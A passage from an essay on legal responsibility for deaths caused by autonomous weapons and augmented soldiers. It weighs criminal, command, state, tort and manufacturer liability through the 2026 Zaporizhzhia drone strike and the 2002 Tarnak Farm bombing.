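The comparison with bridges is limited, though, because civilians under an enemy's drones, unlike people who cross a bridge, don't benefit from the technology and can't vote for stricter standards. Simpson and Müller treat whether risk is distributed fairly as the central moral question and say governments must regulate it. That seems right, but the attacking government would be setting a standard that protects another country's civilians from its own weapons.

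These replies show that someone is usually morally responsible for what today's autonomous weapons do, but that is not enough to establish a crime, because criminal courts usually need proof of a guilty state of mind.

### What each legal route requires

| Route | Who answers | What someone must prove | Main obstacle with autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | An individual | An unlawful attack, and intent or in some courts recklessness | Nobody may have intended the attack |
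| Command responsibility | A commander | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish | A machine cannot commit a crime |
| State responsibility | A state | A breach of international law by its forces | There may be no court to hear the claim |
| War torts | A state | Harm to civilians from an act of war | The system is only a proposal |
| Manufacturer liability | A company | A defect or carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Protections for military suppliers |

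A commander or programmer may help to cause a death without being criminally liable for a war crime. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that a prosecutor must also prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Courts differ on which state of mind they require. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it tried a general for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, but the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge.

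An officer who sends a drone over a civilian market, knowing that it attacks every vehicle it detects, knows that civilians will die. The intent is clear even though software selects the targets. An officer whose drone wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, and who uses it where there are hardly any of them, has probably committed no crime. If the drone wrongly attacks 1 in 5, the officer may be reckless, but a conviction at the International Criminal Court would be doubtful.

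In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof warned that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She thinks that nobody should be criminally liable in such a case, and that the remedy has to come from outside criminal law.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by their troops if they had effective control of them, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone is not a subordinate in this sense. Human Rights Watch (2015) pointed out that a robot lacks the mental state needed to commit a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent. Punishing the drone afterwards would also be meaningless.

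Treating the machine as a soldier would not settle who is responsible. A system that acts at machine speed may give its commander no warning of a particular attack before the harm occurs. This weakens the argument, which *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls tempting, that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" what it would do.

Command responsibility still applies to the people who work with an autonomous weapon. If a crew switches off a filter that protects ambulances, intending to hit them, and its commander finds out and does nothing, the commander can be liable for the crew's crime. If a drone has attacked three buses and a commander keeps launching it over the same road, the commander can no longer claim that a fourth attack was unexpected and may be directly responsible for it.

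A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a machine carried out the final act. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, concludes that military AI raises no unique issue for state responsibility, even if it complicates individual responsibility. Nayak and colleagues agree. A claimant needs to prove that a state controlled an attack only if someone outside its forces, such as a militia, carried it out. The International Court of Justice has set a demanding test for such control.

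The claimant still has to show a breach, and a reasonable mistake about a target, made after proper precautions, may not be one. Even a successful claim normally belongs to the victims' state. Crootof notes in Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* that neither criminal law nor state responsibility gives individual victims a right to compensation. According to Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, states often owe nothing for lawful attacks that kill civilians.

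**War torts.** A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof's 2016 proposal would have made states liable for serious violations of the laws of war even if no individual was guilty. She compared the idea to modern accident law, which developed to deal with the injuries of the Industrial Revolution. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended it to all civilian harm from acts of war, lawful or unlawful. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), she argues for a permanent system because the bodies that states create after particular wars help only the victims of those wars.

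The proposal would give forces a financial reason to reduce errors. If a state had to pay $1 million for each civilian it killed, a better target-recognition system that added $50 to the price of each of 10,000 drones would pay for itself by saving one life. But a rich state might treat payment as permission, so criminal law would still have to apply. The states most likely to kill civilians are also the least likely to join the scheme.

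Rethinking SLIC, a law blog, considers civil claims against manufacturers as a way around the responsibility gap because they do not require criminal intent. The claimant has to show that the company's carelessness caused the death and that the harm was foreseeable. Both are hard to prove if the software learned from data, an army changed its settings and an enemy jammed it.

US law also gives military suppliers special protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A separate exception bars claims over combat activities. In 1992 a federal appeals court relied on it to dismiss the *Vincennes* families' claims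 against both the government and the companies that built Aegis. The Boyle rule gives companies a reason to disclose faults, but responsibility then passes to the government, which usually cannot be sued either.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya strike of 6 July 2026, described earlier, shows how these routes work in practice. Andrew Kramer of the New York Times reported it in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). The strike killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. RegioNews reported that by that evening the regional authorities had counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

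The deaths are certain, but the account of the software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They told Kramer that people had chosen that particular petrol station and left only the aim point, probably its propane tanks, to the software. Some later accounts are vaguer. McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist, writes that people picked the "general target area". The difference matters because choosing only a district, rather than a particular station, leaves most of the decision about what to attack to software.

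Reporters photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, notes that the report does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone was reportedly one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, missing antennas alone would not prove that a drone chose its target, just as the V2U's missing modem did not. The stored code is better evidence, but only the Ukrainian side has described it.

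Even if every detail is correct, people, not software, made the most important choice, which was to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. The drone then failed to clear a nearby building, so the deaths resulted from a flying error on the way to the tanks rather than from the choice of tanks. A remotely piloted drone sent to the same place could have killed the same people.

A prosecutor would therefore begin with whoever chose the station. It was a civilian object unless it was making an effective contribution to Ukraine's military action, for instance by fuelling army vehicles. Lawyers disagree about how far oil facilities qualify as targets. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) examines this dispute in connection with Ukrainian strikes on a Moscow refinery. No public evidence shows military use of this station.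 Even if the military did use it, the attackers would have had to weigh the expected deaths of customers and neighbours.

The pattern of attacks also suggests intent, since repeated strikes on petrol stations are less likely to be mistakes than a single strike. Censor.net quoted the head of the region as saying that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since that morning. Air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

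A real gap in responsibility would arise if, instead, a crew aimed a well-tested drone at a military fuel depot a kilometre away and the software mistook the petrol station's tanks for the depot's because of a fault nobody involved knew about.

| Route | Facts as reported | Imagined mistake |
|---|---|---|
| War crime | Those who chose the station are suspects if they knew it was civilian or expected excessive harm | A conviction is unlikely because nobody meant to attack the station |
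| Command responsibility | A commander who knew of unlawful attacks on stations and let them continue may be liable | No subordinate committed a crime |
| State responsibility | Russia is responsible if the station was not a lawful target | Depends on whether the precautions were adequate |
| War torts | Russia would owe compensation | Russia would owe compensation |
| Manufacturer liability | Developers who taught the software to seek civilian tanks might be accomplices | Families could sue over the faulty recogniser if a court would hear them |

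Responsibility in the reported case may extend far up the chain of command. The ICC has issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and General Valery Gerasimov over attacks on Ukraine's power system. The International Bar Association's *Strategy of darkness* describes the warrants as a challenge to the impunity of senior commanders. But the court would need separate evidence about the petrol stations, and Russia will not surrender its officials.

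A claim against Nvidia would be weak. The company told Kramer that it sells the computer to students, developers and start-ups, and does not sell it in Russia. It also says it cannot track devices after resale. Proof that Nvidia knew a particular reseller was supplying Russian weapons makers would change this. The people who trained the software are much more directly connected to the harm, because someone had to decide that propane tanks were a type of target.

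### The Tarnak Farm bombing

An augmented soldier is still a person who can intend a crime, so these cases usually have a culprit, unlike Sparrow's example. The difficulty is deciding how much of the soldier's conduct to attribute to the augmentation. The best-known case is the bombing at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, on 17 April 2002.

Canadian soldiers were holding a live-fire exercise at night when two American F-16s passed overhead, returning from a long patrol. One of the pilots, Major Harry Schmidt, saw the firing and thought someone was shooting at the aircraft. He asked for permission to fire his cannon. A controller told him to stand by and then to hold fire. Schmidt soon declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

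The US Air Force charged Schmidt and his flight leader, Major William Umbach, with involuntary manslaughter, aggravated assault and dereliction of duty. At a hearing in January 2003, their lawyers said that the Air Force had given the pilots dextroamphetamine, known as "go pills", and that the drug might have impaired their judgment. They also said nobody had told the pilots about the exercise. The Air Force replied that the pills were safe and voluntary. But a commander could ground a pilot who declined them, and such pressure weakens consent.

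The hearing officer found enough evidence for a trial but recommended against one. In June 2003 the Air Force dropped the manslaughter and assault charges. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. In July 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty in a disciplinary proceeding, reprimanded him for arrogance and poor flight discipline, and fined him about $5,700.

No criminal court ruled on whether the drug had contributed, so the case set no precedent for a "go pill" defence. The mixed evidence on dextroamphetamine would not have settled the question either. Nobody can know what the same pilot would have done that night without the drug, and a pilot without it might have been dangerously tired. The outcome shows how blame can narrow to the person who released the weapon, even though the Air Force chose the length of the patrols, supplied the pills, controlled information about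 friendly troops and decided who would face charges.

### How a drug or a brain interface changes blame

Under the Rome Statute, intoxication excuses a crime only if it destroyed the person's ability to understand or control their actions. It does not excuse people who chose to become intoxicated when they knew they were likely to commit a crime, or disregarded that risk. A soldier who obeyed an order to take a pill has a better claim to this defence than one who got drunk before a patrol. But a normal dose of modafinil or dextroamphetamine leaves people able to understand and control their actions, so it would rarely excuse a crime.

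A drug could matter more in deciding whether a mistake was honest or reasonable. If modafinil made an operator overconfident, the operator might glance at a van and sincerely believe it was military. That belief could defeat a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, though perhaps not a charge of negligence under national law. A court could also reduce the sentence if nobody had warned the operator of this effect. Whoever ordered the drug and planned a mission that depended on careful checks would then share the blame.

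A faulty brain-computer interface can break the link between the soldier and the act completely. It could do so in several ways:

- The software reads "hold" as "fire". The soldier did not choose to shoot, so there is no intent and arguably no act by the soldier at all.
- The weapon fires when the brain recognises a figure, before the soldier has decided anything.
- The interface sends a false image of a rifle into the soldier's vision. The soldier chooses to shoot, but because of a mistake that the device created.

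Responsibility changes if the soldier knew about the fault. A soldier who knows that an interface gets 1 command in 17 wrong and still uses it to fire a weapon near civilians has knowingly taken a serious risk. The commander who orders it has also knowingly taken that risk, and has less excuse because the soldier may have had no practical way to refuse.

Command responsibility applies to augmented soldiers as it does to any others, unless the device removed the soldier's intent. In that case, the soldier has committed no crime for which the commander could be held responsible, and a prosecutor faces the same difficulty as with a drone. The prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly, for using a device known to be unreliable.

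### Whether better abilities raise the standard

Augmentation can change what is feasible for an attacker verifying a target. If a headset shows a soldier a child behind a hedge 300 metres away, the soldier has to take the child into account, even if the child could not have been seen without it. The headset's recording may also prove what was on the display.

Expecting augmented soldiers to show better judgment in general would be unfair. A drug that speeds up reactions does not improve judgment, and an interface that transmits commands faster gives the soldier no extra time to think. Soldiers should be held to a higher standard only for the ability that an augmentation actually improves, and only while it works. Otherwise a soldier could be ordered to use an augmentation and then judged more harshly because of it. The higher expectations should apply first to the military force, which chose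 the augmentation and can decide which missions depend on it.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who absorbs blame can protect the system's designers and managers in the same way. This is the reverse of a responsibility gap, but fear of a gap makes it more likely, because an institution that needs someone to answer for a death will find it easiest to name the person who acted last.

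The Patriot crews of 2003 had seconds to question a system they had learned to trust. In the earlier example of eight munitions arriving together, the operator had two seconds for each check but needed five. Disciplining that operator for missing a civilian van would punish them for an error that the planners had made almost certain.

Before blaming an operator, investigators should find out whether the operator could realistically have stopped the system from acting. They can also put several trained crews through a simulation of the same event without telling them the outcome. If eight out of ten crews make the same mistake, the fault probably lies mostly in the design or the training, whereas if only one does, the original operator is more likely to be at fault. A badly designed display does not excuse an operator who clearly sees an ambulance and approves the strike.

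### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, target lists and approvals | Who chose the target and what they knew | The attacking force |
| Software version, training images and test results | What the software could attack and its known faults | The developer and the attacking force |
| Wreckage and computer memory | Parts, route and stored target types | The state where the weapon fell |
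| Operator's video | What the operator saw and did | The attacking force, unless someone intercepts it |
| Drug, sleep and medical records | The operator's condition | The military medical service |
| Raw brain signals and the commands decoded from them | Whether the soldier or the software made the error | The force or the device's maker |
| Sales records | How a part reached the weapon | The manufacturer and resellers |

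Video can be especially useful evidence when a drone is remotely piloted. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* notes that the operator's view may help establish what the operator knew and which target they selected. If the video shows the drone following one person for some time, a claim that the attack was an accident is hard to believe. An autonomous drone may leave no such recording, or one that no person ever watched.

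System records like those described earlier can partly replace it. According to the Lieber Institute, a good record can also show whether the sensors agreed and whether the software's output fluctuated before settling. But the record cannot show that what the sensors detected was real. If an enemy had fed false signals to a group of drones for weeks, their logs could still look orderly. Investigators therefore also need independent evidence of what was at the scene, such as witness accounts, satellite images and street camera footage.

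The force under suspicion holds most of the evidence of intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could keep everything needed to establish responsibility and disclose none of it to its own public. The Zaporizhzhia drones were unusual because they carried unencrypted memory and some failed to explode. Even so, the computer could show only what the software was looking for. Russian records would show which officer chose the petrol station and why.

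Courts that hear claims between states can make some allowance when one side controls the evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed freer use of circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where direct proof would have been. A body that awards compensation could do the same when a force withholds its drone logs. A criminal court has less freedom because it must presume that an accused officer is innocent, even if the officer's government withholds evidence.
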